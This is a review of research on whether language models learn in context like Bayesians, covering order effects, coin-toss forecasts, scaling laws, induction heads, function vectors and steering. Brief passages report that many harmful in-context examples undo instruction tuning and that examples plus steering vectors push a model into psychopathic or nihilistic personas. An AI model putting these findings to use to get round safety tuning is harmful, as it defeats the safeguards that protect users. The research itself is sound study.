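The preprint tests two open-weight models, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-14B, on series of zeros and ones. Its Bayesian reference has a prior that adds half an observation to each count, so after three ones and a zero, the probability of another one is 3.5/5, or 0.70. After 256 observations, the excess loss on the next symbol was 0.020 bits for the smaller model and 0.011 bits for the larger. With four possible symbols instead of two, the excess was 0.039 bits for the smaller model and 0.022 bits for the larger.

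Averaging the forecasts over orders reduced the divergence in the binary task to 0.0022 and 0.0010 bits. About nine-tenths of the original divergence therefore seems to come from order effects. This fraction is approximate because the preprint calculates the KL divergence in one direction for single orders and in the other for the averaged forecasts.

All these figures use a probability floor. Before scoring a forecast, the researchers mix it with 1% of a uniform distribution, so neither binary outcome gets less than 0.5%. This limits the penalty for confident mistakes. If the Bayesian reference gives an outcome 10% and the model gives it 0.01%, the excess loss is 0.86 bits without the floor and 0.30 with it. The preprint describes the floored forecasts as distinct from the model's native behaviour.

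The scores also ignore any probability the models gave to anything other than the permitted symbols. This hardly matters after 256 observations, because the models gave the permitted symbols over 99.9% of the probability. After four observations, however, Qwen2.5-7B gave them only 91%. Counting the missing 9% as an error would add about 0.14 bits, far more than the 0.011-bit difference between its averaged forecast and the Bayesian one.

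### Which rivals the comparison excludes

To find out whether the models resemble a Bayesian more than some other statistician, the preprint compares them with a maximum-likelihood predictor, which forecasts the raw frequency. The results for Qwen2.5-7B were:

| Binary observations | Divergence from the Bayesian forecast (bits) | How much further the model was from maximum likelihood (bits) |
|---|---|---|
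| 4 | 0.011 | 0.134 |
| 16 | 0.015 | 0.007 |
| 64 | 0.009 | 0.002 |
| 256 | 0.002 | 0.000 |

The comparison is informative only for small samples, a limitation acknowledged in the preprint, because the two references converge as observations accumulate. Even with four observations, much of the difference comes from series in which only one symbol has appeared. After four heads in a row, maximum likelihood assigns tails a probability of zero, or 0.5% with the floor, while the Bayesian reference assigns it 10%. Any predictor that avoids such extremes will be closer to the Bayesian reference. In the preprint's comparison with the add-one rule, the differences were much smaller and changed sign between settings. Because that rule is the posterior predictive for a uniform prior, this comparison did not test a non-Bayesian alternative.

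A more serious rival is a forecaster that gradually forgets old tosses, such as a program that moves its forecast by a twentieth of the error after each toss. With a fair coin and a long series, this program loses about 0.02 bits per toss, as Qwen2.5-7B did. Across shuffles of a series, the average toss at each position equals the overall frequency, so the program's forecasts, averaged over orders, almost exactly match the Bayesian forecast. Nearly all of its loss therefore comes from order effects, which is the same pattern as the model's. The preprint didn't compare the models with such a program.

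In a harder test, on regression, the researchers gave the models noisy number pairs, with outputs rounded to a single digit, and scored the probabilities of the next digit. The Bayesian reference's forecast is wider when the examples leave the answer uncertain. The rival forecast used the least-squares line and a fixed amount of noise. With four examples, Qwen2.5-7B's forecasts were closer to the Bayesian ones than to the rival's in 95% of prompts, by 0.65 bits on average. They also tended to be wider where the Bayesian ones were wider, with a correlation of 0.57 that rose to 0.74 with 16 examples.

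That correlation is better evidence than the coin results, because a predictor that hedged by the same amount everywhere would not produce it. But the model was 0.77 bits from the Bayesian reference with four examples and 0.47 bits with 16. A method that copies the outputs of nearby examples, and widens its forecast where there are few, might also have matched the changes in width.

### Positional encoding as a source of order effects

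Transformers usually receive a positional encoding, which tells them where each token is in the text. In one experiment, the researchers changed only the position numbers given to Qwen2.5-7B, keeping its weights and the tokens the same. They used 64 prompts of 16 observations and tested each prompt in 16 different orders. With ordinary positions, the variance of the forecasts across orders was 0.0051. When the numbering restarted at each example, the variance fell to 0.00024, about 21 times lower. Shifting each example's positions by a random amount didn't reduce the variance.

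Restarting the numbering also raised the forecasts' average loss slightly, from 0.616 to 0.636. Since the part of the loss due to order fell, the identity above implies that the error of the averaged forecast must have risen by more. This may be because the model never trained on text whose position numbers keep restarting. In a control task where the first example had a special role, restarting the numbers raised the loss from 0.12 to 0.66, as expected if the model relies on positions to identify which example came first.

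In the preprint, the researchers also trained small four-layer transformers on coin tosses, either with no positional encoding or with one of four common types. Without an encoding, the variance across orders was zero to within numerical precision. The researchers conclude that the encoding, not the architecture, causes failures of exchangeability. However, they had built these networks to pool information from all positions equally when there was no encoding, which guaranteed the result. In most language models, each token can attend only to earlier ones, so order can affect the forecast even without an encoding.

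The networks that did have encodings had order variances between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁶, thousands of times lower than Qwen2.5-7B's. Over 200 tosses, their order-averaged loss was about 0.002 bits per toss above the Bayesian reference, and even the worst order in the sample added less than 0.01. An encoding therefore makes order effects possible, but training on data in which order is irrelevant can almost remove them. Language models train on text in which order usually matters, and this probably explains more of their sensitivity to order than the encoding alone does.

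### Order effects on questions and evidence

Unlike coin tosses, most questions people ask language models have no Bayesian reference. Researchers can still measure how much order effects worsen a model's forecasts on these questions, because the calculation needs only the right answers and the model's forecasts with the examples in several orders.

Chlon and colleagues did this for 3,059 questions, each with a set of evidence passages that should support the same answer in any order. They prove an upper limit on the average difference between orders, based on how much the model's answer changes when a passage moves by one place. If this sensitivity is inversely proportional to the passage's rank, the limit grows with the logarithm of the number of passages. The measured differences also grew roughly logarithmically. According to the preprint, averaging over orders in the same experiment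 lowered the loss by 0.15 bits per token for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and by 0.014 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The reduction was about ten times larger for Qwen, although the two models are similar in size.

On MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice exam questions, the effect was much smaller. The researchers gave Qwen2.5-7B eight solved examples in 16 different orders for each of 1,200 questions. Averaging the forecasts across orders reduced the loss by about 0.003 bits and left accuracy almost unchanged at 70%. The averaged forecast got 359 questions wrong, and the model got 319 of those wrong in every order, so most of its mistakes did not depend on order. Neither result is evidence about whether the models are Bayesian, because averaging can only reduce the mean loss for any forecaster.

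### Counts, posteriors and finished forecasts

The preprint also reports that linear probes recovered the number of ones and the total number of observations almost perfectly from the activations of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. To test whether a model uses these numbers, the researchers applied activation patching, which copies an activation from one run into another.

They paired prompts with different counts and found the four directions that best captured the differences between the paired activations at a given layer. They then copied only the part of the activation along those directions from one prompt to the other. This restored 88% of the difference in the forecasts at layer 24 of the model's 28, and 85% at layer 26. Copying along random directions of the same size had almost no effect.

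These directions affect the forecast, but they may not encode counts. The researchers derived them from differences between activations and did not check whether they matched the directions the probes had found. Late in the network, the activation may already contain the finished forecast, and copying that forecast would change the output too. The researchers also tried layer 12, where a finished forecast is less likely, but reported results only for the two late layers.

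Even if the directions carry counts, the patch can't show whether the model keeps two counters or a posterior. A better experiment would use prompts that give the same forecast from different amounts of evidence, such as one head in two tosses and twenty in forty. If the model holds a posterior, its forecast should respond differently to new tosses in the two cases.

Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, come close to this. They took the average difference between activations after records with 75% heads and records with 25% heads, and added it to the activations at the end of another record. This steering changed the forecast much as a different record would. Sixteen new tosses undid the change in two models with eight billion parameters, but a neutral passage of the same length did not. A stored posterior based on a long record should have changed less after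 16 tosses. They conclude that the models store an answer without the evidence behind it, and recompute the amount of evidence from the text. That resembles the induction circuit that counts again from the tokens at each step. But steering may capture only part of how a real record changes the activations, so the result weakens the computation claim without refuting it.

### Biased priors and short memories

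Gupta and colleagues asked the simpler question of whether language models start with a sensible prior about coin tosses and update it correctly. They had several models with up to about nine billion parameters complete sentences such as "I flipped a coin and it landed on", using 50 wordings. Every model favoured heads. Stating the coin's bias in the prompt hardly helped the models without instruction tuning, which usually gave heads a probability of 60–80% whatever the stated bias. Three example tosses improved the forecasts considerably, but even 100 didn't make them fully accurate.

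To examine how the models update, they gave them 50 tosses of a coin that landed heads 75% of the time, followed by 50 tosses of one that landed heads 25% of the time. They compared the models' forecasts with those of a filter that keeps a count α for heads and a count β for tails. After each toss, the filter multiplies both counts by γ, adds one to the count for the outcome, and forecasts heads with probability α/(α + β). With γ = 1, this is ordinary Bayesian updating. A smaller γ gives less weight to older tosses.

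The best-fitting γ was well below 1, at 0.88 for Llama-3.1-8B, 0.69 for Mistral-7B and 0.33 for OLMoE. Gupta and colleagues call this local Bayesian updating with a slight discount. But after many tosses the total count settles at 1/(1 − γ), and from then on the filter moves its forecast by a fraction 1 − γ of the error after each toss. With γ = 0.8, the fitted formula therefore becomes the non-Bayesian rival, the program that always moves by a fifth, which violates exchangeability.

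At γ = 0.33, the latest toss has two-thirds of the weight. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's conclusion that most errors come from bad priors and not from faulty updates, since a bad prior would matter less with every toss. Some forgetting is sensible here because the coin changes. Fitting γ separately to series from a constant coin would show whether the models forget there too.

Instruction-tuned models had a much lower γ in two of the three pairs in the results, and the researchers describe this as the general pattern. In the third pair, Mistral-7B, instruction tuning raised γ from 0.69 to 0.91.

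Samanta and colleagues found errors in the opposite direction. They gave seven models, with 3 to 70 billion parameters, 100 tosses of a coin with a constant bias. The smaller models' forecasts stayed too close to one half. The larger models distinguished better between coins with different biases, but their forecasts often overshot towards 0 or 1 while the Bayesian forecast stayed moderate. Giving the tosses one at a time in a conversation, instead of all in one prompt, also changed the forecasts, mainly in the smaller models.

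A squared-odds forecaster would also overshoot, so it would be a natural rival model to fit here. The prompt may also contribute to the overshooting, because the models had to predict the next flip, with heads and tails as the possible answers. The best single guess for a coin that lands heads 75% of the time is always heads, so a model that puts nearly all its probability on heads may be answering that question correctly rather than estimating that tails is almost impossible.

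### How much evidence a forecast is worth

A forecast of 0.5 might rest on two tosses or on forty. Li and colleagues measure this difference by giving a model some initial evidence with a proportion π of heads, then m new tosses with a proportion κ, and fitting

forecast = c + aπ + Sκ

The old evidence is worth m × a/S new tosses. For a Bayesian with a uniform prior who sees 64 tosses and then 16 more, a is 64/82 and S is 16/82, so the old evidence is worth 16 × 4 = 64 new tosses, as it should be.

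Across nine models with 8 to 397 billion parameters, a written record of 64 tosses counted as 20 to 53 tosses. A program that gives older tosses less weight could explain this. With γ = 0.98, 64 old tosses would count as about 30. With the γ of 0.88 that Gupta and colleagues found for Llama-3.1-8B, they would count as only about two. The two studies' estimates of how fast models forget therefore differ greatly, perhaps because the coin changed in the earlier study.

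When the prompt gave only the totals, such as 48 heads and 16 tails, models gave the same evidence the weight of anywhere from 9 to 151 tosses. Larger models were no closer to the correct 64 than smaller ones. Forgetting can't explain the range, because totals don't show which tosses came first. Models with 8 to 12 billion parameters gave a summary the weight of a few dozen tosses whether it reported 8 observations or 64. A forecaster that ignored sample size and combined the stated proportion with the new one in a fixed ratio would do the same. Li and colleagues don't fit such a forecaster, but it would be the right non-Bayesian comparison.

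The form of the evidence also determined which predictions it affected. In Llama-3.1-8B, a record of 64 tosses strongly affected the probability the model gave the next outcome but barely changed its answer when asked how many of the next hundred tosses would be heads. Stating the coin's probability did the reverse. This helps explain why Gupta and colleagues, who looked only at the probability of the next outcome, found that models ignored stated biases.

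When a model first wrote the counts into its reasoning, it weighed 64 tosses as if there were between 58 and 67, in either form. Its answer followed the written count even when that count was wrong. So the models can weigh evidence almost as a Bayesian would once the counts are written out, but they don't reliably do it from the raw record. Averaging over orders wouldn't fix this, because the totals are the same in every order.

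### Scaling laws for the number of examples

Most tasks have no formula for the exact posterior, but a Bayesian account still predicts how forecasts should improve with more examples. Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, derive such a curve. Suppose the prompt comes from a task that gives each correct example probability P₊, while the alternatives give it probability P₋, and the prior weights are ρ₊ and ρ₋. After n examples, the expected probability of the next correct one is

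(ρ₊P₊^(Kn+1) + ρ₋P₋^(Kn+1)) / (ρ₊P₊^(Kn) + ρ₋P₋^(Kn))

The coefficient K lets each example count for more or less than one full update. With P₊ = 0.8, P₋ = 0.2, a prior of 10% for the right task and K = 1, the probability rises from 0.26 to 0.38, 0.58, 0.73 and 0.78 over the first four examples, then levels off at 0.8.

The comparison with non-Bayesian rivals is more explicit here than in the coin studies. Arora and colleagues fitted the same data with two power laws and with a logistic curve in the logarithm of n. They trained small transformers on GINC, the artificial dataset of Xie and colleagues, and also used seven existing language models with up to 405 billion parameters. The errors, relative to the average probability, were:

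| Curve | GINC, all data | GINC, predicted from the first 5% | Existing language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian | 0.028 | 0.049 | 0.163 |
| Power law | 0.027 | 0.062 | 0.168 |
| Bounded power law | 0.027 | 0.114 | 0.164 |
| Logistic | 0.027 | 0.081 | 0.160 |

The Bayesian curve best predicted the rest of the GINC data from the first few examples, the most demanding test in the table. On the existing models, the logistic curve fitted slightly better. Arora and colleagues say their results are compatible with a Bayesian account but don't prove it, because the other curves fit equally well.

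The Bayesian curve is even harder to interpret because of its form. With two groups of tasks, it is a logistic curve in n that runs from about P₋ to P₊. Any mechanism that gradually switches from one response to another could produce the same shape without weighing hypotheses. The derivation also treats all examples as identical, so the curve provides no information about order effects.

The fitted parameters could provide better evidence than the quality of the fit. The true prior over GINC's five concepts is uniform, and the fitted priors were noisy but roughly uniform. Longer examples also gave a higher K, as they should if they carry more information. A stronger test would be to train on an uneven mixture and check whether the fitted priors follow it.

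This matters for how Arora and colleagues interpret instruction tuning. They found that tuning lowered the fitted prior for harmful behaviour in Llama-3.1-8B, but enough examples of that behaviour in the prompt still brought it back. Calling this a change in the prior depends on the Bayesian reading, but the practical finding that tuning delays the behaviour without removing it does not.

### Whether the reply meets the martingale critique

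The reply is right that exact exchangeability is a stricter standard than good prediction. The preprint itself concludes that order effects rule out exact agreement with a posterior, but not forecasts nearly as good as a Bayesian's. Its coin results support the second conclusion for two small models from 2024, subject to the floor, and nobody has repeated the measurements on larger models. The preprint has not been peer reviewed, unlike its companion, which appeared at a machine learning conference in 2026.

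A forecaster who gives a fair coin a 0.58 chance of heads instead of 0.50 loses about 0.020 bits. After 256 tosses, a Bayesian with a nearly flat prior is uncertain about the coin's bias by only about 0.03, so a typical error from reordering the same tosses would be more than twice that uncertainty. This would hardly matter to someone who wants the next token, but it would make the forecasts unreliable for deciding how sure to be about a drug's effect, as in the trial that Falck and colleagues used to motivate their tests.

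The two sides also measure different failures. The "Quantified Martingale Violation" of Chlon and colleagues limits how much predictions differ between orders of the same data, not how much they drift on imputed data. The squared-odds forecaster ignores order, so order adds nothing to its loss, yet it still drifts. Its total excess loss would reflect its bad forecasts on real tosses, but not how its error grows along a series it generates itself. The reply includes no test of such series, on which Falck and colleagues found their largest violations.

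The reply therefore mostly shifts the question from whether a model's uncertainty is coherent to how much its incoherence increases loss on real data. Someone would have to generate long series from the order-averaged forecasts, shuffling the prompt before every toss, and check whether the drift disappears to answer the original critique. Averaging over shuffled prompts helped Jayasekera and colleagues with single imputed examples, but it remains untested on long series.

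## Removing and transplanting attention-head outputs in language models

Researchers can find out which parts of a language model produce its predictions by disabling an attention head (ablation) or by transplanting the head's output into a run on a different prompt. Comparing the predictions with a Bayesian reference can't show this. Ablating heads in small models provided the strongest evidence for induction heads, and transplanting head outputs led to the discovery of function vectors.

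### The evidence for induction heads

Olsson and colleagues studied 34 transformers with up to about 13 billion parameters. They tracked the difference in each model's loss between the 50th and 500th tokens, and identified induction heads by testing every head on repeated sequences of random tokens.

In models with more than one layer, induction heads appeared abruptly early in training, between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens. Over the same period, the loss difference rose from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4 nats, and it stayed there for the rest of training. A difference of 0.4 nats means the model typically gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50. The predictions also changed as expected if the models had started copying. In the opening of a Harry Potter novel, the models got better at completing the repeated name "Dursley" and worse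 at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" up to that point in the text.

The shared timing is only a correlation. Training might at that point produce a more general ability to combine heads in different layers, which could lead to both induction heads and other kinds of in-context learning. To test the connection, the researchers changed the architecture. They made the earlier head of the induction circuit unnecessary by mixing each position's key vector with the one before it:

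k′_j = s·k_j + (1 − s)·k_{j−1}

Each head learns its own value of s between 0 and 1. One-layer transformers normally show little in-context learning by this measure, but they then acquired it, and deeper ones acquired it earlier than usual. This is better evidence than the timing alone, although larger models could still have other mechanisms.

The ablations are the strongest evidence, but they cover only small models. In small transformers without multilayer perceptrons, almost all of the loss difference seemed to come from induction heads. Olsson and colleagues consider the ablations only suggestive for small models with multilayer perceptrons, where in-context learning could also come from interactions between attention layers and multilayer perceptrons. Removing one head can also understate its importance if another head performs the same function.

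"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" gives examples of heads in large models that do more than copy. One head was tested on lines such as "June grape: 1" and "blue pear: 3". The number depends on whether the first word is a month or a colour and whether the second is an animal or a fruit. At the colon, about 65% of the head's attention went to earlier lines of the right category. Equal attention to four equally common categories would have put 25% there. The same head also copied random sequences. A head that helped with translation was a less clear example, because it scored only 0.20 on the copying test, while a head that copied literally scored 0.89. These examples make the broader hypothesis plausible, but they don't show how much in-context learning such heads account for.

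### Extracting and inserting a function vector

Todd and colleagues looked for heads whose output could restore a task that the prompt no longer demonstrated. Their procedure has four steps:

1. For each task, such as giving antonyms, they average each head's output at the last token over many prompts with correct examples.
2. They shuffle the outputs in the prompts, so that every input has a random partner, and run the model on the result.
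3. During that run, they replace one head's output with its average for the task and measure how much the probability of the right answer rises.
4. They repeat this for every head, select the heads with the largest average effect across tasks, and add up those heads' average outputs for the task they want.

The sum is the task's function vector. For GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, they used 10 of its 448 heads. They then added the vector to the residual stream at the last token, about a third of the way through the network. Average accuracy on six tasks was:

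| Model | Query alone | Query with vector | Shuffled examples | Shuffled examples with vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J (6 billion parameters) | 5.5% | 57.5% | 39.1% | 90.8% |
| GPT-NeoX (20 billion) | 6.7% | 57.1% | 32.5% | 90.7% |
| Llama 2 (70 billion) | 8.2% | 83.8% | 52.3% | 96.5% |

These figures include only queries that the model answers correctly after ten proper examples, so ordinary in-context learning would score 100%. The vectors also worked in sentences unlike the original prompts. When prompted with "The word [query word] means", GPT-J gave an antonym 1.5% of the time without the antonym vector and 55% of the time with it.

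The vectors had much less effect when the researchers added them in late layers, which suggests that the vectors start a computation that later layers carry out. The vectors also contain more than a list of likely answers. When Todd and colleagues converted the vector for capital cities into words, the top results included Moscow, Bangkok and Paris. But vectors rebuilt from the 100 most probable words usually worked badly. For antonyms, the rebuilt vector reached 5% accuracy, compared with 48% for the original.

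Hendel and colleagues transplanted the whole residual-stream vector at the final arrow instead of selecting heads. This vector normally depends on both the query and the examples, so they first ran the examples with a dummy query such as "Plum". They took the vector from a middle layer and inserted it at the same layer in a run that contained only the real query and an arrow, so the later layers had no access to the examples. Across 18 simple tasks, the models kept 80–90% of their ordinary accuracy with the vector and only 10–20% without it.

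In another test, the prompt gave examples of one task and the inserted vector came from a different one. With examples of the past tense and a vector for the "-ing" form, the model gave the "-ing" form 95% of the time. For two other pairs of tasks, its output matched the vector's task 77% and 78% of the time.

These experiments show that a single vector can be enough to make a model perform a task, but not that the model relies on the heads carrying that vector when it has proper examples. It might also use the examples through another mechanism.

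### Which heads few-shot accuracy depends on

Yin and Steinhardt (2025) tested this in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* by removing both kinds of head from 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. Seven were from the open Pythia family, four were versions of GPT-2, and one was Llama 2 7B.

They gave every head two scores. The induction score is the share of its attention that a head gives to the token an induction head should copy, measured on a sequence of 50 random tokens that appears twice in a row. The function-vector score is the effect that Todd and colleagues measured, averaged over tasks. In seven of the twelve models, no head was in the top 2% on both scores, and in the other five the overlap between the two top groups was 5–15%.

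Heads' induction and function-vector scores were still correlated. In most models, function-vector heads were at about the 90th to 95th percentile for induction scores, and induction heads ranked about as high for function-vector scores. Removing many strong induction heads will therefore also remove some function-vector heads, whose loss may be responsible for the damage.

To separate the two, Yin and Steinhardt removed the top 1% to 20% of a model's heads by one score, but kept any that were in the top 2% by the other. They replaced each removed head's output with its average over the task prompts, because setting it to zero could put the network in a state that never occurs in normal use. They identified function-vector heads on 26 tasks and measured accuracy on 19 others, using 100 prompts per task and ten examples per prompt. They also measured the loss difference on 10,000 ordinary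 texts.

| Heads removed | Effect on few-shot accuracy | Effect on the loss difference |
|---|---|---|
| Function-vector heads, keeping the top induction heads | Large fall | Smaller than for induction heads in models above 345 million parameters |
| Induction heads, keeping the top function-vector heads | Similar to removing random heads in models above 1 billion parameters | Larger than for function-vector heads in models above 345 million parameters |

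The gap in few-shot accuracy widened with model size, while the gap in the loss difference narrowed. In the 70-million-parameter model, the two kinds of head had similar effects on accuracy.

Removing induction heads did reduce few-shot accuracy when the researchers did not protect the heads that were also of the other kind, so the overlap explains part of the earlier evidence for induction heads. Yin and Steinhardt think the choice of measure explains more of it. Training also suggests that the measures differ, because few-shot accuracy in the Pythia models kept rising, whereas Olsson and colleagues found that the loss difference stayed constant after its early jump. There is therefore still good evidence that induction heads are a mechanism for the broad kind of in-context learning, but much less that they are the main mechanism for learning tasks from examples in models with more than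 a billion parameters.

The comparison favors function-vector heads because their score measures how much they improve answers to few-shot prompts. It isn't surprising, then, that removing them lowers few-shot accuracy, even on new tasks. The induction score only measures where a head attends in random text. The negative result for induction heads is therefore more informative than the positive one for function-vector heads. Ranking induction heads by their effect on copying would make the comparison fairer.

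The scores also make the mechanisms look more distinct than they are. Todd and colleagues found that function-vector heads attend mostly to the outputs of the examples. In the food prompt, these outputs follow the earlier arrows, so an induction head would attend to them too. Copying both "Red" and "Green" would add a mixture of colours to the residual stream, which could help later layers produce the right kind of answer. But some of the heads Todd and colleagues selected did not show the induction pattern on other repeated text, and the vectors rebuilt from output words usually failed. Copying outputs could therefore supply part of a function vector, but probably not all of it.

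### How heads change during training

Pythia's developers published copies of each model from many points in training, so Yin and Steinhardt could follow individual heads. Induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000. Function-vector heads appeared around step 16,000, in slightly deeper layers, and their scores kept rising until the end of training. Many of these heads had high induction scores early on, which fell as their function-vector scores rose. Yin and Steinhardt found no head that changed in the other direction.

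Yin and Steinhardt suggest that induction may be a stepping stone to the more complex function-vector mechanism. This doesn't explain why some function-vector heads never had high induction scores. Alternatively, the heads that seem to change from induction to function-vector heads may perform both functions, and their induction scores may fall because their attention is divided. However, removing function-vector heads with low induction scores still reduces few-shot accuracy, which is evidence against this explanation. Removing induction heads during training would show whether function-vector heads can form without them. Yin and Steinhardt leave this experiment to future work.

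Few-shot accuracy began to improve at about the time induction heads appeared, well before strong function-vector heads appeared. Induction heads may therefore contribute more to few-shot learning early in training than they do in finished models, on which most of the ablations were done.

### Feed-forward layers and other kinds of task

Comparisons between attention heads leave out the feed-forward layers (multilayer perceptrons). Saldaña Ulloa (2026), in *Reading Without a Reader*, removed the top induction head from eight small models and tested them on completing copied sequences, the task that should suit induction heads best. In three models, this reduced performance significantly more than removing random heads, but the effect was weak or not significant in the GPT-2 family. Removing the feed-forward block in the same layer reduced performance about as much as removing the head, or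 more. In Pythia-70M, the copying score fell by 2.16 without the block and by 1.41 without the head.

This comparison is also uneven, because one side is a whole block and the other is a single head. The block may also support prediction in general, not copying in particular. Still, the result shows that an important induction head isn't necessarily the most important component, even for copying. The weak effect in GPT-2 could mean that other heads do the same job, so removing one head from each model can't show how much induction heads contribute as a group.

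Pouw, Mohebbi and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning in Speech Language Models*, found stronger evidence for the role of induction heads. They studied SpiritLM, a version of Llama 2 7B trained further on speech and text. The model learned to read a sentence aloud from a few written sentences paired with recordings, even when these examples shared no words with the new sentence. Removing the top induction heads eliminated this ability.

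This would contradict Yin and Steinhardt only if the removed heads had low function-vector scores. The task may also matter. To read a sentence aloud, a model has to keep its place in the text and produce the right sound for each word in turn. Olsson and colleagues found a translation head that similarly moved through a sentence in one language to help predict the next word in another. A task such as giving an antonym doesn't require keeping place in a text, so induction heads could be essential for reading aloud and much less important for short answers.

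### One retrieved task or a summary of a posterior

The function-vector results of Todd and colleagues and Hendel and colleagues fit both Bayesian inference and the retrieval account, in which examples select a task that the weights already store. Both studies used clear examples, and a Bayesian posterior also selects a single task when the examples are clear enough. After ten pairs such as "France → Paris", nearly all the probability is on naming the capital, so a vector that summarises the posterior could be almost identical to one that identifies only that task.

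Ambiguous examples could show whether a model's vector represents one retrieved task or summarises a posterior over tasks. The pair "Singapore → Singapore" fits both copying the input and naming the capital, so a Bayesian who considers the two tasks equally likely would divide the probability for "Italy →" equally between "Italy" and "Rome". If the model retrieves one task at a time, its vector should be close to either the copying vector or the capital vector. If the vector summarises a posterior, it should be between them, and adding "France → Paris" should move it most of the way towards the capital vector. Researchers would have to check individual prompts, because a model that retrieved copying for half of the prompts and capitals for the other half would also have an average vector halfway between the two.

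Prompts that mix examples of both tasks are harder to interpret, because the Bayesian answer depends on the hypotheses. Suppose a prompt has three examples of naming the capital and one of copying. A forecaster might assume that the whole prompt has one main task, which 90% of the examples follow while the rest follow the other task. Each capital example then multiplies the odds for capitals by 9 and each copying example divides them by 9. Another Bayesian might assume that every example comes from one of the two tasks at an unknown rate, with a uniform prior on the rate. The table compares them with a rule that uses the raw proportion:

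| Examples (capital, copying) | Probability that capitals are the main task | Probability that the next pair names a capital, if the rate is unknown | Raw proportion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 1 | 98.8% | 67% | 75% |
| 30, 10 | Almost 100% | 74% | 75% |

If such a prompt produced a vector between those of the two tasks, that would be evidence against the model retrieving only one task, but it wouldn't show that the vector represents a posterior. Varying the number of examples while keeping the proportion from each task fixed would give more information.

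*Everything Everywhere All at Once* (2024) extracted task vectors from Llama-3 8B using prompts that mixed tasks. One set mixed translation into French, German and Italian, and another mixed copying the first number, copying the second and adding the two. The researchers compared the vectors for different proportions of the tasks by projecting them onto two axes with linear discriminant analysis, which finds the directions that best separate labelled groups. The plots can show whether the mixtures fall in order between the single tasks. But because the axes are chosen to separate the groups, a position on the plot can't be read as a posterior probability.

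*How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* (2026) examined how the head with the largest function-vector effect in gemma-2-2b, a small open model, handles ambiguous examples. Before the head's key vectors included information from the rest of the prompt, the keys for ambiguous and unambiguous examples were mixed together. Afterwards, the keys for unambiguous examples formed a separate group closer to the query vector, so they should receive more attention. This suggests that the head can give more weight to examples that identify the task, as Bayesian inference would. However, like a statistical induction head, it could produce the same average after one clear example as after ten.

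The closest match to a posterior comes from transformers trained on known tasks. In three experiments with three tasks each, *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) estimated each task's vector from 1,024 sequences and described the activations as a mixture of these vectors. As the context grew, the mixture weights closely followed the exact posterior. In two of the experiments, the pattern was less simple in the late layers, where a token's encoding depended on the task.

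This is what a summary of the posterior should look like, and it is harder to explain if the network retrieves one task at a time. But like a successful probe, it doesn't show that the network uses the weights as probabilities. To test that, researchers could change the mixture weights directly and check whether the immediate prediction and the response to further evidence both change as Bayes' rule requires.

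### Examples as evidence and steering as a change of prior

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, combined examples with the kind of steering that Li and colleagues used on coin tosses, which adds the average difference between activations on two contrasting sets of prompts. The paper's formula for the log-odds of a behaviour is

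log-odds = b + am + γN^(1−α)

where N is the number of examples and m is the strength of steering. In the Bayesian interpretation, b is the initial log-odds, the examples add evidence and steering changes the prior. The researchers estimated a, b, γ and α from the language model's behaviour.

Suppose b = −4, a = 1, γ = 1 and α = 0.5. Without steering, the behaviour becomes more likely than not when √N exceeds 4, or after more than 16 examples. Steering with m = 1 lowers the threshold to 9 examples, and steering with m = −1 raises it to 25. A small change in steering could therefore cause a large change in behaviour if the prompt is near the threshold.

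The main experiments used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and five personas, including psychopathy and moral nihilism. Prompts contained up to 128 example yes-or-no answers that a person with the trait might give. "Yes" matched the persona for only half of the statements, so a general tendency to agree would not have looked like learning the persona. For steering strengths left out of the fit, the predicted and actual probabilities had an average correlation of 0.98. The formula also predicted how many examples would make the persona dominant, with a correlation of 0.97.

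These are good predictions from four fitted numbers, but a mechanism that weighs no hypotheses could produce the same logistic shape, just as it could produce the scaling curve of Arora and colleagues. A constant shift in the log-odds could be a change of prior, a fixed amount of extra evidence or a direct push towards an answer. The exponent also departs from ordinary Bayesian updating. If the examples were independent and equally informative, the evidence would grow in proportion to N, which would require α = 0. Bigelow and colleagues instead use a discount that matches the slower growth other researchers had observed.

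The researchers also report that their formula fits average behaviour better than individual responses. They tested only two competing concepts at a time. Steering usually worked in just one or a few layers and had no clear effect in some models. When the researchers scaled the steering vectors to the same length, those calculated from prompts with several examples had a weaker effect than those from a single query. They call this result counter-intuitive and do not explain it.

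A changed prior should continue to influence forecasts as new evidence arrives. Li and colleagues' steered coin forecasts failed this test, because 16 new tosses undid the change. Repeating the test with the persona vectors would show whether new evidence also undoes their effect.

### Recognizing a task and learning one

Examples can help a model recognise which familiar task the prompt calls for, or learn a new mapping. According to Pouw and colleagues, Min and colleagues found in 2022 that prompt format and the type of input affect classification more than correct labels do. This suggests that the examples mainly help the model recognise a familiar task. For example, a film review followed by "positive" or "negative" indicates sentiment classification even if the label is wrong.

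The finding is compatible with a Bayesian account, in which format and vocabulary are evidence about the task. But the pairings of inputs with labels are evidence too, so if a model assigns a high probability to correct labels under the usual sentiment task, a long series of wrong labels should eventually make that task unlikely.

Todd and colleagues' tests with shuffled examples show that correct pairings can matter a great deal. GPT-J's accuracy was 5.5% with no examples and 39.1% with shuffled ones. The test included only queries that the model answered correctly after proper examples, so the maximum gain was from 5.5% to 100%, and shuffled examples closed about 36% of that gap. For Llama 2 70B, they closed 48%. Selecting queries this way probably overstates the importance of correct pairings. The result also doesn't show that the model learned a new mapping, because correct pairs may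 simply be better than shuffled ones at identifying a stored task such as antonyms.

A task with changed labels is a better test of learning. Bigelow and colleagues gave the language model financial sentences whose "positive", "neutral" and "negative" labels no longer had their usual meanings, so recognising the task as sentiment classification and applying it as usual would give wrong answers. Their formula for how behaviour changes with more examples fit about as well as it did for the personas, which counts against the view that models ignore labels. This learning may still be limited, since there are only six ways to match three labels to three sentiments. The model could retrieve its existing knowledge of sentiment and use the examples to work out the new labels.

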